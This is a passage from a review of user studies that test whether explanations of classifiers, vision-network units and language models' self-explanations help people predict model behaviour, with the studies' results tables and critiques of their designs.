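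Before they saw explanations, participants predicted about 63% of outputs correctly on film reviews and 71% on income records. The table shows the change in accuracy afterwards in percentage points, with the half-width of the 95% confidence interval. The first two columns combine both kinds of test, and the last two combine both datasets.

| Method | Film reviews | Income records | Forward tests | Counterfactual tests |
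|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +0.99 ± 9.58 | **+11.25 ± 8.83** | +5.70 ± 9.05 | +5.25 ± 10.59 |
| Anchor | +1.71 ± 9.43 | +5.01 ± 8.58 | +0.86 ± 10.48 | +5.66 ± 7.91 |
| Prototype | +3.68 ± 9.67 | +1.68 ± 10.07 | −2.64 ± 9.59 | **+9.53 ± 8.55** |
| Decision Boundary | −1.93 ± 13.25 | +5.27 ± 10.08 | −0.92 ± 11.87 | +2.48 ± 11.62 |
| Composite | +3.80 ± 11.09 | +0.33 ± 10.30 | −2.07 ± 8.51 | +7.36 ± 9.38 |

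Only the two changes in bold are statistically significant: LIME on income records (p = 0.014) and Prototype in counterfactual tests (p = 0.032). Hase and Bansal suggest that prototypes may help only when people can see them beside the input. They stress that the intervals are wide, so a method without a significant effect may still be useful.

The two positive results are uncertain. The table contains twenty comparisons, which overlap because every response counts once under its dataset and once under its type of test. If none of the methods worked and the comparisons were independent, an average of one would be significant by chance, and the chance of two or more would be about one in four. Neither result is significant after a Bonferroni correction for twenty comparisons, which requires a p-value below 0.0025. LIME's gain on income records also combines forward and counterfactual tests,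 so it does not show that LIME helped in both.

The study also had no control group that repeated the test without explanations, because everyone saw them in the second half. Hase and Bansal attribute any improvement to the explanations, but participants were also seeing the same material for a second time. This repetition probably helped little in the forward tests, since accuracy fell on average with three of the five methods. In the counterfactual tests accuracy rose with all five, so some of Prototype's 9.53-point gain could come from practice.

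The results make it hard to rank the methods simply. Anchors looked clearly better than LIME when students could skip cases. When participants had to answer every case and the data were balanced, LIME had the larger average gain on the same kind of income records, though the intervals for the two methods overlap and the studies differed in other ways.

#### Why an explanation helps with one item and not another

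Hase and Bansal looked at individual counterfactual items to see what participants could have learned from the explanations. Their example of a success is the "Pretty much sucks" review. LIME's baseline and its weights for "funny" and "moment" added up to 1.04 in favour of a positive label, while "sucks" counted only 0.23 against it.

In an example of a failure, the model labelled "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" positive and the altered version, "A teary film, simple in form but vibrant with devoid events", negative. With explanations, only 7 of 13 answers were right, and no explanation method raised accuracy above its level before explanations.

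The anchor for the original was the single word "bittersweet", which the altered version did not contain, so the rule no longer applied. LIME gave a baseline of 0.91 and five words with weights below 0.04. Three of these words had changed, but their weights were too small to suggest that the label would flip. Decision Boundary offered another altered sentence, about a "sappy" film that was "simple in link but unique with human events". That sentence was negative, but participants could not easily tell whether it resembled the altered version in the ways that mattered. The prototype was a review of a different film, with no important words marked.

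An anchor gives a sufficient condition for an output, but answering a counterfactual question often requires knowing what is necessary for it. A reader who knows that "bittersweet" guarantees a positive label cannot tell from this what the model will predict when the word is removed. An explanation can therefore be correct about the original input but useless for answering the test question.

### Letting participants edit the input

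People usually learn how a device works by trying things out, but the tests described so far did not let participants do this. *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (Arora, Pruthi and colleagues, 2021) let participants change an input and see how the model responded. The two models classified hotel reviews as genuine or fake. One was a logistic regression with a weight for each word, and the other was based on BERT, a language model that researchers often adapt for classification.

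Using fake reviews as the subject also addressed the problem of participants predicting a model's output by guessing the true label. People can identify fake reviews only about 60% of the time, while the models were right on 88% to 90%. If a person's errors and the model's were unrelated, someone who judged only whether each review was genuine would match a model with 90% accuracy on about 58% of reviews. This reduced the need to deliberately choose reviews the model got wrong.

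For each training review, participants first guessed the model's label. They then saw the correct answer, the model's confidence and, in the explanation groups, highlighted words. They had up to three minutes to edit the review to lower the model's confidence or flip its label, and the label, confidence and highlights updated as they typed. Participants could rephrase the review but not alter the guest's experience of the hotel. For example, they could change "My husband and I" to "We" but could not add that the staff were unfriendly.

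One test review followed every two training reviews. The task was the same, and participants still saw the live label and confidence, but not the explanation. Each person worked through 20 training and 10 test reviews in 90 minutes, making about 7.5 edits per review, and so saw the model's response to roughly 225 different texts. The study had 173 participants from Mechanical Turk in seven groups of about 25 and cost about $4,000.

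#### Prediction did not improve

In the two groups that worked with the logistic regression, participants guessed the label correctly 53.1% of the time without explanations and 54.5% when the highlights showed the word weights. For BERT, the figures were 57.1% without explanations, 56.4% with LIME, and 56.6% with integrated gradients, which adds up the output's sensitivity to each word along a path from a blank text to the real one. None of the differences was significant.

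Arora and colleagues consider this stronger evidence against the explanations than earlier null results, because their participants could experiment with the model and because even the weights of a simple linear model did not help. However, the accuracy figures combine all 30 reviews. In the training phase, participants guessed on each review before seeing its explanation, so their first guesses could not benefit from any explanation. Including those guesses makes any later improvement harder to detect.

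#### What the edits showed

Results on the editing task did differ by explanation method. Arora and colleagues trained a linear model to imitate BERT on 13,700 other hotel reviews, where it gave the same label as BERT 88.2% of the time. One group saw highlights based on the linear model's word weights. Another saw these highlights and a list of the 20 words that counted most towards "genuine" and the 20 that counted most towards "fake". The table shows how well participants manipulated BERT in the test phase, when the highlights and the list were no longer available.

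| Explanation during training | Labels flipped | Average drop in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.4% | 9.2 points |
| LIME | 7.7% | 6.1 points |
| Integrated gradients | 13.6% | 10.4 points |
| Highlights from the imitation | 21.3% | 14.9 points |
| Highlights and word list from the imitation | 31.6% | 23.6 points |

Only the group with the word list did significantly better than the group without explanations, flipping labels 18.7 percentage points more often (95% confidence interval 10.8 to 26.6). About 18% of the participants' insertions in the test phase contained words from the list, so they evidently used what they had seen. For the logistic regression, the word weights lowered the model's confidence in the test phase by an extra 2.9 points, but this effect is doubtful because the interval (−0.2 to 6.0) includes zero.

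Participants who could flip almost a third of BERT's labels by editing reviews predicted its labels correctly only 55.7% of the time. One likely reason is that prediction requires adding up many small influences in both directions, while an edit only has to push far enough in one. A list of words that matter across reviews is also easier to reuse than highlights that apply to one review. Participants had live feedback on their edits even in the test phase, so they could try one remembered word after another until the label flipped.

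The editing task is close to Doshi-Velez and Kim's original counterfactual task. Arora and colleagues automated the scoring by running every edit through the model, though they still had to check by hand that participants had followed the rules. They also scored the edits against BERT rather than the imitation, so their result shows that people can learn something true about the larger model from a simple imitation of it.

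### What the controls cost

Each control makes a score easier to interpret but moves the test further from how people encounter a model in practice, most clearly when the test balances correct and incorrect outputs. A network that is right on 81% of film reviews is wrong on 19%, but in a balanced test half of the outputs shown are mistakes. If an explanation helps most when the model is wrong, the test will exaggerate its everyday value.

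In Nguyen's results for the discussion posts, with ten highlighted words, the word-deletion method beat random highlights by an average of 6.6 percentage points where the network was right and 22 points where it was wrong. These figures suggest a gain of 14.3 points on a balanced sample but about 7.5 points on ordinary posts, because the network was right 93.9% of the time. A study can report both gains if it scores the model's correct and incorrect outputs separately. However, participants who know that the model is wrong half the time may guess differently from people who expect it to be right, and separate scoring doesn't correct for this.

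Separating learning from testing makes participants rely on memory. Hase and Bansal's participants had to remember what they had learned from 16 examples, and some said this was difficult. A poor forward score could then mean that the explanations were uninformative or that participants had forgotten them. Arora and colleagues reduced the demand on memory by placing a test review after every two training reviews. Researchers could also let participants keep the explained examples in front of them, as users of a real system often could.

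Using the same examples for every method can also put some methods at a disadvantage. An anchor is informative only about inputs its rule covers. Ribeiro and colleagues calculated that a random anchor for one of their rearrest models covered 4.8% of new cases on average, whereas ten anchors chosen to complement one another covered about half. Hase and Bansal did not choose examples this way, because two of their other methods had no comparable notion of coverage and because they doubted it would work for text. This kept the comparison consistent, but anchors might have done better with examples chosen to suit them. Hase and Bansal also point out that they gave participants the same number of examples for each method, but could have given them the same amount of time instead.

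One problem with the counterfactual test is that the altered inputs can be unrealistic. A program replaced up to five words in each review with words of similar meaning or use, which produced phrases such as "vibrant with devoid events". For the income records, it changed one to three characteristics at random, without checking that the result described a plausible person. Hase and Bansal accept that nobody would write such reviews, but they argue that the model will still respond to them somehow and that they wanted to assess all of its behaviour. This argument is reasonable for a test of general understanding, but weaker for a test of whether people can predict the model in normal use, since they may fail because they cannot make sense of the sentence. Writing natural alterations by hand is expensive, and *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) notes that later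 researchers have used language models instead.

Forcing participants to answer hides whether they know the limits of what they have learned, which Ribeiro and colleagues wanted to find out. Experimenters can recover some of this information by also asking participants how confident they are, as Nguyen did.

Later studies have adopted these controls unevenly. *ConSim* (2025) separates the examples used for learning from those used for testing, and *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* measures predictions before and after explanations, as Hase and Bansal did. By contrast, in *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery* (2025), participants predicted each model's output using an explanation that showed how much each concept had contributed to the possible labels. The texts were chosen so that every model was right on 80%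 to 90% of them, so a participant could have predicted 80% to 90% of the outputs by labelling the texts correctly, without using the explanations.

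## Studies of image classifiers and of single neurons

Explanations of image classifiers are often pictures. The most common is the heat map, a feature attribution that colours each region of an image by how much it contributed to the output. Example images are photographs, or patches of photographs, that the model treats as similar to the new image. A program makes synthetic images by searching for whatever a part of the network responds to most strongly.

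Visual explanations require more interpretation than a list of words does. If LIME marks "funny" in a film review, readers know what the model responded to. If a heat map marks a fox's ear, the model may have responded to the ear's shape, its colour or the texture of the fur, and viewers have to compare several images to find out which. Prior knowledge is also a serious problem, because most people recognise what is in a photograph at once.

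### Heat maps of wolves, leaves and foxes

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, tested six heat-map methods with 1,150 people on Mechanical Turk. In each of three sessions, participants studied five images with the model's outputs and then predicted its output for seven new images, choosing between two labels. Heat maps appeared only with the study images, which stayed available during the test so that participants had less to remember.

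Each person saw one method on one dataset, so practice affected all groups alike, unlike in Hase and Bansal's study. One comparison group saw no heat maps. Another saw maps that marked the visually striking parts of each image and did not depend on the model. This second group was included to check whether any extra picture would help by keeping people engaged. About 30 people in each group passed the attention checks.

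The three datasets represented different uses of an explanation:

- **Huskies and wolves.** The classifier had learned from biased photographs and relied on the background, such as snow or grass, instead of the animal. Participants had to discover this.
- **Leaves.** The classifier separated two plant families that lay people cannot easily tell apart, using details such as veins and leaf edges.
- **Foxes.** A standard network often confused red foxes with kit foxes in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Participants had to work out when it went wrong.

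Half of the outputs shown for the animal images were wrong, as in Hase and Bansal's study. Colin and colleagues did not balance the leaf images this way because they expected participants to have no botanical knowledge.

Their score for a method, called Utility, is a ratio where the simulatability gain is a difference. For session $k$ it is

$$U_k = \frac{A_{\text{with},k}}{A_{\text{without},k}}$$

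The overall score, called Utility, is the area under the curve of these ratios, which is roughly their average. With Grad-CAM, which produces coarse heat maps from a late layer of the network, accuracy on huskies and wolves was 77.6%, 85.7% and 84.1% in the three sessions. Without heat maps, it was 55.7%, 66.2% and 62.9%. The ratios are therefore 1.39, 1.29 and 1.34, and the Utility is 1.34. In the table, bold marks methods that did significantly better than no heat map.

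| Method | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency | 1.06 | **1.13** | 1.00 |
| Gradient × input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.15 | **1.11** | 0.98 |
| SmoothGrad | **1.20** | **1.13** | 0.93 |
| Occlusion | **1.22** | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| Grad-CAM | **1.34** | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Maps unrelated to the model | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

The ratio is hard to compare across datasets because it cannot exceed $1/A_{\text{without}}$. People without heat maps averaged 62% on huskies and wolves and 75% on leaves, so the highest possible scores were about 1.62 and 1.33. SmoothGrad's Utility is lower on leaves than on huskies and wolves, even though it removed about 40% of the errors on leaves and only 32% on huskies and wolves.

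The methods that helped depended on what the classifier used. Saliency, which measures how sensitive the output is to each pixel, was among the best methods for leaves but joint worst for huskies and wolves. Colin and colleagues suggest that its fine, speckled maps are better for showing leaf veins than a snowy background, for which coarse maps work better. SmoothGrad, which averages saliency maps over noisy copies of the image, was the only method that helped significantly on both datasets.

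No method helped on foxes. Participants averaged 60% without heat maps and 54% to 60% with them. Colin and colleagues attribute this to heat maps showing which parts of an image the model used but not which features it detected there. They measured how similar the highlighted regions of the two classes looked, and found that heat maps were less useful when the regions were more alike. The explanation is plausible for two kinds of fox, but the evidence is thin because the comparison covers only three datasets, which also differ in the classifier and in how regular its mistakes were.

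#### Usefulness and automatic scores

Developers of heat maps usually evaluate them without people. A common faithfulness test, called deletion, removes the pixels that the map ranks highest and records how far the classifier's score for its label falls. A large fall means that the map highlighted pixels that mattered to the model.

Colin and colleagues found at best a weak relationship between this score and Utility, and possibly a negative one. On the two datasets where heat maps helped, some of the methods with the best faithfulness scores were the least useful to people. The trend is uncertain because the study covered only six methods on three datasets, but a high deletion score clearly did not guarantee a useful map. The two tests measure different things, since a map can mark exactly the right pixels without showing the viewer what about them matters.

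Other experiments support the same conclusion. *Quality Metrics for Transparent Machine Learning With and Without Humans* (2021) reports that automatic measures did not reflect what made explanations interpretable to people. In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) found almost no correlation between people's confidence in a model's output and three measures of how well the heat map covered the object in the image.

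### Comparing heat maps with prototypes

HIVE was designed mainly to compare different forms of explanation on the same tasks. Kim and colleagues tested Grad-CAM and three classifiers built to be explained. BagNet scores small regions of an image, adds up the scores for each label and shows them as a heat map. ProtoPNet compares regions of the image with patches from training photographs, and ProtoTree arranges such comparisons in a decision tree. Kim and colleagues tested all four on classifying photographs of 200 bird species, which few lay people can identify. They also tested the two heat-map methods, Grad-CAM and BagNet, on ImageNet photographs. They ran 19 studies with 50 people each.

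In the agreement task, participants saw one output with its explanation and judged whether the output was correct. The display left out species names so that they had to rely on the explanation. The table gives the results for birds.

| Method | Correct outputs judged correct | Wrong outputs judged correct |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 72.4% | 67.2% |
| BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% |
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% |
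| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% |

With every explanation method, people believed more than half of the wrong outputs. Kim and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias and conclude that explanations create trust even when the model is wrong. The study does not show how much the explanations contributed, because no group judged outputs without them. They left out such a group because people who saw neither explanations nor species names would have had no relevant information to judge by. But that group would have shown how often people say "correct" by default.

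In the distinction task, participants could not simply agree by default. They saw explanations for four possible labels, without the labels' names, and chose the one they thought was correct. With Grad-CAM, they chose correctly for 71.2% of the birds that the model had labelled correctly, but for only 26.4% of those it had labelled incorrectly. Guessing would give 25%.

For the heat-map methods, participants also chose the label they thought the model had predicted, which is a simulation task. Each option came with its explanation, so there was label leakage by design, though leakage raises scores only if people can read the answer from the display. BagNet always predicts the label with the most strongly coloured map, so participants only had to pick that one. They picked it for 50.4% of correct outputs and 30.0% of wrong ones, probably because the maps for the leading labels looked so similar.

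When the model was wrong, participants using Grad-CAM identified its output 53.6% of the time, about twice as often as they identified the true species. The maps helped them predict the model's mistakes but not correct them. The visible price formula had a similar effect in Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues' experiments.

#### Simplified explanations

The explanations differed so much that Kim and colleagues had to change some of them to make a comparison. A ProtoPNet explanation normally includes ten prototypes with their source photographs, heat maps, similarity scores and weights, but the team removed most of this after pilot tests. The ProtoTree model had 511 decision nodes, but participants made only the last two decisions themselves.

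Colin and colleagues object that an evaluation should also measure complexity, so simplifying the harder methods makes the comparison unfair. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that HIVE hid the models' activation values and grouped prototypes by class, so participants did not follow the models' process. Both criticisms mean that the results apply to the simplified displays and may not hold for the original methods.

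Simplification explains only part of the difficulty. People's ratings of how well a ProtoTree prototype matched an image region had almost no correlation (0.06) with the model's similarity scores. Someone whose judgments of similarity differ from the model's scores will struggle to predict its decisions, even if they understand decision trees perfectly.

### Predicting one unit inside a network

Researchers can ask people to predict the activation of a single unit inside the network instead of the classifier's final label. A unit in these studies is usually a channel, a group of artificial neurons that respond to the same pattern at different places in an image. The unit's activation is the average of these neurons' activity. It is high for some images and low for others, and people can try to learn which.

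One way to explain a unit is a feature visualization, a synthetic image that activates it strongly. A program starts with random noise and repeatedly adjusts the pixels to approach

$$x^* = \arg\max_x a_u(x)$$

where $a_u(x)$ is the activation of unit $u$ for image $x$. Developers add constraints to make the results less noisy, and critics doubted that the attractive images still showed what the units respond to.

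Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, tested this with a forced-choice task. One side of the screen showed nine reference images that activated a unit strongly, and the other side showed nine that activated it weakly. The reference images were either synthetic images or ordinary photographs. Between the two sets were two new photographs, one from each extreme. Participants chose the photograph that they thought activated the unit strongly and rated their confidence.

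The first experiment covered 45 units of GoogLeNet, an image classifier also known as Inception V1, and had ten participants familiar with such networks. Participants were right 82% of the time with synthetic images and 92% with photographs, which were included only as a baseline. They answered about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs. Without reference images, they did little better than chance.

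A second experiment, with 23 people and 80 units, confirmed the advantage of photographs over synthetic images. Experts did no better than lay participants. Accuracy rose from 73% with a single strongly activating photograph to 91% with nine photographs from each extreme of activation. With synthetic images, it rose from 64% to 72%.

Photographs may have had an advantage because the images to be judged were also photographs. Borowski and colleagues answer that people mainly want to know how a network treats natural images. This justifies the comparison, but participants may still have simply matched pictures that looked alike.

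#### Covering part of the image

Photographs alone may not show whether a unit responds to dogs' eyes or dogs' faces, because the two usually appear together. Supporters of feature visualizations claimed that these synthetic images isolate the feature that activates the unit.

In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested that claim by changing the image, which makes the task resemble counterfactual simulation. Participants saw a photograph that strongly activated a unit and two copies of it, each with a square patch covering a different place. They were asked to choose the copy that would activate the unit more. In total, 323 crowd workers and two of the researchers completed more than 12,000 trials.

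Participants were right 60% of the time without reference images, 68% with synthetic images, and 66% to 67% with photographs and other alternatives. The synthetic images helped, but there was no evidence that they conveyed causes better than photographs. The 60% baseline shows that people can partly succeed without knowing anything about the unit, perhaps by assuming that the main object in the picture matters most.

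### Nine networks and 767 units

In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) reused the original task to test whether units become easier to understand as networks grow. They compared nine image classifiers, from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million parameters, to a model with 89 million. Some were trained on about one million images and others on 400 million.

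For each network and type of explanation, 63 people on Mechanical Turk judged 84 randomly chosen units, with 30 responses per unit. In total, more than 1,900 people gave over 130,000 responses on 767 units. Of these responses, 76,000 passed all quality checks, about 35 times as many as Hase and Bansal collected.

With photographs as references, participants averaged about 80% for every network. Neither more parameters nor more training data made units easier to predict, and participants scored slightly lower on the newest designs than on GoogLeNet. Photographs again worked better than synthetic images in every network where Zimmermann and colleagues tested both. They tested enough units to detect differences of ten percentage points, the smallest they considered important in practice, so they could have missed smaller effects of scale.

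The score of 80% depends on using extreme images. For two of the networks, Zimmermann and colleagues kept the same references but repeated the test with less extreme photographs, first from the 99th percentile of a unit's activations and then from the 95th and 85th. Accuracy fell sharply at the first step, and with synthetic references it dropped almost to chance. In a collection of a million photographs, about 10,000 activate a unit more strongly than one at the 99th percentile. People who can recognise the images that activate a unit most strongly may therefore know little about how it responds to most others.

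#### Studies from 2026

Recent experiments have adapted the task to other parts of networks. A network may represent a feature through a combination of units, which testing one unit at a time would miss. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) instead tests features found by sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that break down a model's internal activity into many features, only a few of them active at once. Participants see images that strongly activate a feature, with heat maps showing where it occurs. Some then click where they expect the feature to appear in a new image, and others describe it in their own words. Unlike choosing between two whole images, clicking requires participants to locate the feature.

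*Efficient coding along the visual hierarchy* (2026) keeps the two-choice format but uses groups of 24 images. Participants decide which of two groups matches a third, in 100 trials covering 50 channels of a network. The experiment compares networks with the same architecture but different training, including an untrained network. This control shows how well people can match images when the network has learned nothing.

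### Why the studies could grow

Each item in the unit task is a choice between two pictures, which takes seconds. Participants in Zimmermann and colleagues' 2023 study earned $2.79 a session, based on a target of $15 an hour, which implies about 11 minutes for 40 scored trials, practice and attention checks. Participants did not need to know what a neural network was. The 2021 instructions described an image as "favored" by a machine, and lay people did as well as experts in the earlier laboratory experiment.

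To study another network, researchers replace the pictures but keep the same interface, and a computer can find the correct answers from the activations. Participants cannot succeed by giving the true label, because the question is not about labels, so researchers don't need to balance correct and incorrect outputs.

The explanations do not always transfer as easily. For each unit, Zimmermann and colleagues had to adjust how they generated synthetic images, and a batch took between two and 90 minutes on a graphics processor. They did not use synthetic images for two vision transformers, a newer type of network, because they found no sound way to generate them.

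The studies of whole classifiers grew partly for the same reasons. Colin and colleagues limited the choice to two labels and needed only five to eight minutes per person, so testing one method on one dataset cost about $50. One HIVE study with 50 people cost $70. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* still cites Colin and colleagues' work as an example of costly, hard-to-scale human studies. Both can be true, because each test is cheap but the number of tests multiplies quickly. Kim and colleagues add that the main obstacle is usually the time and expertise needed to design a study, which others can save by reusing its interface.

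Zimmermann and colleagues estimated that running even the unit task on all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units would require over 200,000 responses and cost about $25,000. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) proposes replacing participants with a program that measures how similar each new image is to the reference images.

### A unit is not a decision

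The unit studies became larger by testing a narrower kind of prediction. Participants who learn that a unit responds to feathers can predict that it will be active for a photograph of a parrot, but not whether the classifier will label it "parrot", because that depends on how the network combines this unit with thousands of others. Slack and colleagues' participants struggled to combine the units of a very small network even with a worksheet. Someone who knew every unit in GoogLeNet separately would still have a far larger calculation to do to predict the network's output.

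The score for a unit also does not depend on how much the unit affects the classifier's output. A unit that detects a clear pattern can score 95% even if it barely affects the output, while a unit that decides many outputs may score near 50% because it is hard to describe. An average over randomly chosen units counts both equally. To test whether knowing about units helps people predict the classifier's decisions, researchers would have to show participants explanations of several units, ask them to predict the classifier's label, and compare their answers with those of a group that sees only the images and labels.

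## Studies of language models that explain their own answers

When researchers asked GPT-4 whether it is hard to get a BLT in Casablanca, it answered yes. It explained that Morocco is a mostly Muslim country where people seldom eat pork, and that a BLT contains bacon. A reader of this explanation would expect GPT-4 to answer yes when asked whether pork belly is also hard to find in Casablanca, but it answered no.

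The example comes from *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, in which Chen, Zhong and colleagues tested self-explanations with counterfactual simulation. The changed input in their task is a follow-up question, such as the one about pork belly.

### What changes when the model writes the explanation

A self-explanation is text that a language model writes to explain its own answer, whereas LIME and Grad-CAM calculate an explanation from a model's behaviour or its internal values. The model can write out reasoning steps before it answers (a chain of thought) or justify its answer afterwards (a post-hoc explanation). Both forms usually state the answer, so researchers use follow-up questions to avoid label leakage.

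Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, doubt that a language model's explanation of its own answer shows how it reached that answer. The model generates the explanation by the same process as the answer, without access to information about that process, and asking for an explanation can change the answer. The explanation might still help people predict the model's answers, so a prediction test is useful here.

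Herrewijnen and colleagues also point out that a language model's answers and explanations can differ between runs, and that removing a comma from the prompt can change the output. This variation limits simulation accuracy. If a model answers "yes" to a question in seven runs out of ten, the best prediction is "yes", and it will be right only 70% of the time. Researchers can remove the variation between runs by making the model choose the most probable next word at every step, but its answers may still depend on small details of wording.

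Another difficulty is that participants often know the subject. Chen and colleagues took many of their questions from StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require several steps of general knowledge, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop. Their models answered 75.9% of these questions correctly on average, so a participant who always gave the true answer would have scored 75.9% at predicting the models' answers. Machine simulators can also rely on knowledge of the subject, and in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* some scored above 70% when given only the task and the possible labels.

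Researchers therefore tell participants to predict what "the robot" will answer, even if they think that answer is wrong. Items are most revealing when the explanation contains a false claim. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, the model's explanation is that black bears can use chopsticks because omnivores can. A participant who applies this claim will predict that the model will also say pigs can use chopsticks, while one who answers from personal knowledge will predict the opposite.

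### Judging what an explanation implies

Writing follow-up questions by hand is expensive, so Chen and colleagues had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write ten for each StrategyQA explanation. They instructed the models to write questions whose answers someone could confidently guess from the explained model's first answer and explanation. In a second task, the explained model chose the more helpful of two replies to an online post, and each explanation had six follow-up items.

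Participants did not agree on which answers they could predict. In one case, the model explained that a monkey would not outlive a human because monkeys live for about 20 years and humans for about 80. The follow-up asked whether turtles can outlive sharks. Some participants thought the answer was predictable because the explanation showed that the model compares lifespans. Others disagreed because the explanation gave no lifespan for turtles or sharks.

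To reduce such disagreements, Chen and colleagues framed prediction as an entailment task, in which participants judged whether the original question, answer and explanation together implied an answer to the follow-up. Participants had to accept the model's claims, including false ones, but could fill gaps with common knowledge, such as the fact that pigs are omnivores. If no answer followed, they marked the follow-up as unsimulatable, and it did not count towards the score.

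Let $C^*$ be the set of follow-up questions to which an explanation $e$ implies an answer. For a question $x'$ in this set, let $h_e(x')$ be the answer a person infers and $o_{x'}$ the model's actual answer. Simulation precision is then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{1}{|C^*|}\sum_{x' \in C^*} \mathbf{1}[h_e(x') = o_{x'}]$$

where the bracketed term counts 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. If an explanation implies answers to six of ten follow-up questions and the model gives five of those answers, its precision is 5/6, or 83%.

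A second score, generality, measures how varied these questions are:

$$\text{generality} = 1 - \frac{1}{|C^*|(|C^*|-1)}\sum_{x' \ne x''} \alpha(x', x'')$$

Here $\alpha$ is the similarity between two questions, measured, for example, by the words they share. The claim that humans do not eat meat has higher generality than the claim that Muslims do not eat pork, because it applies to more varied questions. Both scores are needed because an explanation could achieve perfect precision by applying only to a few near-identical questions.

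#### Agreement and results

The participants were Mechanical Turk workers who had answered at least nine of eleven questions correctly in a qualifying test. Three workers judged each item. Chen and colleagues measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when people agree as often as they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. It was 0.504 on StrategyQA and 0.265 on the task with two replies, so even the entailment rules left much to individual judgement. For their main results on that task, they used GPT-4 instead of people. The precision figures below are from StrategyQA, where people made the judgements.

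| Explained model | Chain of thought | Post-hoc explanation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 77.3% | 76.8% |
| GPT-4 | 81.1% | 83.9% |

Chen and colleagues expected chains of thought to be more precise, because the model writes them before answering, but they found no clear difference. They consider a precision of about 80% low for yes-or-no questions, where guessing gives 50%.

The figure is hard to interpret without a comparison group. It is not far above the 76% that someone could score on the original questions by knowing the true answers, although the follow-up questions may have been easier or harder. It also covers only the follow-up questions that counted as simulatable, about 59% of the total. If people had tossed a coin for the rest, they would have matched the model on about 67% of all the follow-up questions.

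One control shows that the explanations affected people's judgements. Chen and colleagues took questions the model had answered correctly and made it justify the answer it had rejected. Precision fell from 83.4% with normal explanations to 38.2%. The measure can therefore detect a very bad explanation, but the control does not show how much a normal one helps.

Under the entailment rule, a participant who suspects that GPT-4 will contradict itself about pork in Casablanca must still give the answer that the model's explanation implies. Precision therefore measures how consistently the model follows its explanations as people understand them, not how well people could predict the model using everything they know about it.

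#### Convincing explanations

Chen and colleagues also asked people to rate how plausible the explanations were, based on their facts and logic. These ratings barely correlated with precision (0.012), although raters agreed somewhat with one another (0.388). Chen and colleagues conclude that training a model to produce explanations people like may not make its behaviour easier to predict.

The conclusion is reasonable, but the correlation is weaker evidence than it appears. It is calculated across four explanations of each question, and each explanation's precision is based on only about six simulatable follow-ups. If the true precision were 80%, chance alone would give these scores a standard deviation of about 16 percentage points, while the largest difference between the averages in the table is about 7 points. This much noise would shrink a real correlation considerably, though probably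 not to zero.

### Summaries and medical advice

Scoring is harder when the output is a paragraph, because even someone who understands exactly how a model summarises news will not predict the wording of a summary. Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues (2025) therefore scored the content of the output piece by piece in *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks*.

They had GPT-4 Turbo summarise news articles and answer patients' medical questions, with an explanation each time. GPT-4 Turbo also wrote three new inputs for each explanation and split the explanation into "atomic units", or single pieces of information. Student annotators, three for each task, then checked which units appeared in the new input and in the model's output for it. A new article counted as simulatable only if it contained every unit, and precision was

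$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{units that appear in the new output}}{\text{all units in the explanation}}$$

For example, an explanation might list the key event, a quotation, a date and a place. If the new summary leaves out the quotation, precision is 0.75. For medical questions, the patient's details had to appear in the new question and the recommendations in the new answer.

| Task | Explanation | Generality | Precision |
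|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries | Chain of thought | 0.52 | 0.81 |
| News summaries | Post-hoc | 0.49 | 0.89 |
| Medical advice | Chain of thought | 0.20 | 0.51 |
| Medical advice | Post-hoc | 0.26 | 0.59 |

Limpijankit and colleagues suggest that models explain themselves better on tasks that depend on a skill, such as summarising, than on tasks that depend on knowledge, but the study's design allows other interpretations. The prompt for the news task required abstract explanations that did not mention the article's topic. One example advised highlighting the subject's key decision, the reasons for its success and the main outcomes. Most competent summaries of a similar story would include these, so readers might expect them without any explanation. The study had no comparison group that could test this.

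On the medical task, a model can lose points for responding sensibly to new facts. In an example from Limpijankit and colleagues, a model might advise a user who gets chest pain during exercise to exercise less intensely. If the user adds that they recently started taking a high-caffeine supplement, the model might instead advise them to stop taking it. The explanation of the first answer may have been accurate, even though the second answer doesn't repeat its recommendation. The medical materials also had problems. GPT-4 Turbo split only 57% of the medical explanations correctly, compared with 96% for news, and only 52 of its 90 new medical questions were simulatable.

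The annotators in this study checked outputs they could already see rather than predicting them. Chen and colleagues had suggested keeping prediction in such tasks by showing people the model's real output among fake ones and asking which is real. If the explanation is that names are important, for instance, the fake summaries should leave names out. Researchers could give the same choice to people who have not seen the explanation and calculate a simulatability gain, though the result would depend heavily on how well they designed the fakes.

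### A comparison with and without explanations

*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, by Hong and Roth, includes the comparison that these two studies lack. Its 28 volunteers, all bachelor's to doctoral students, predicted GPT-4's answers to follow-up questions based on 50 StrategyQA questions. Most of the volunteers used language models often.

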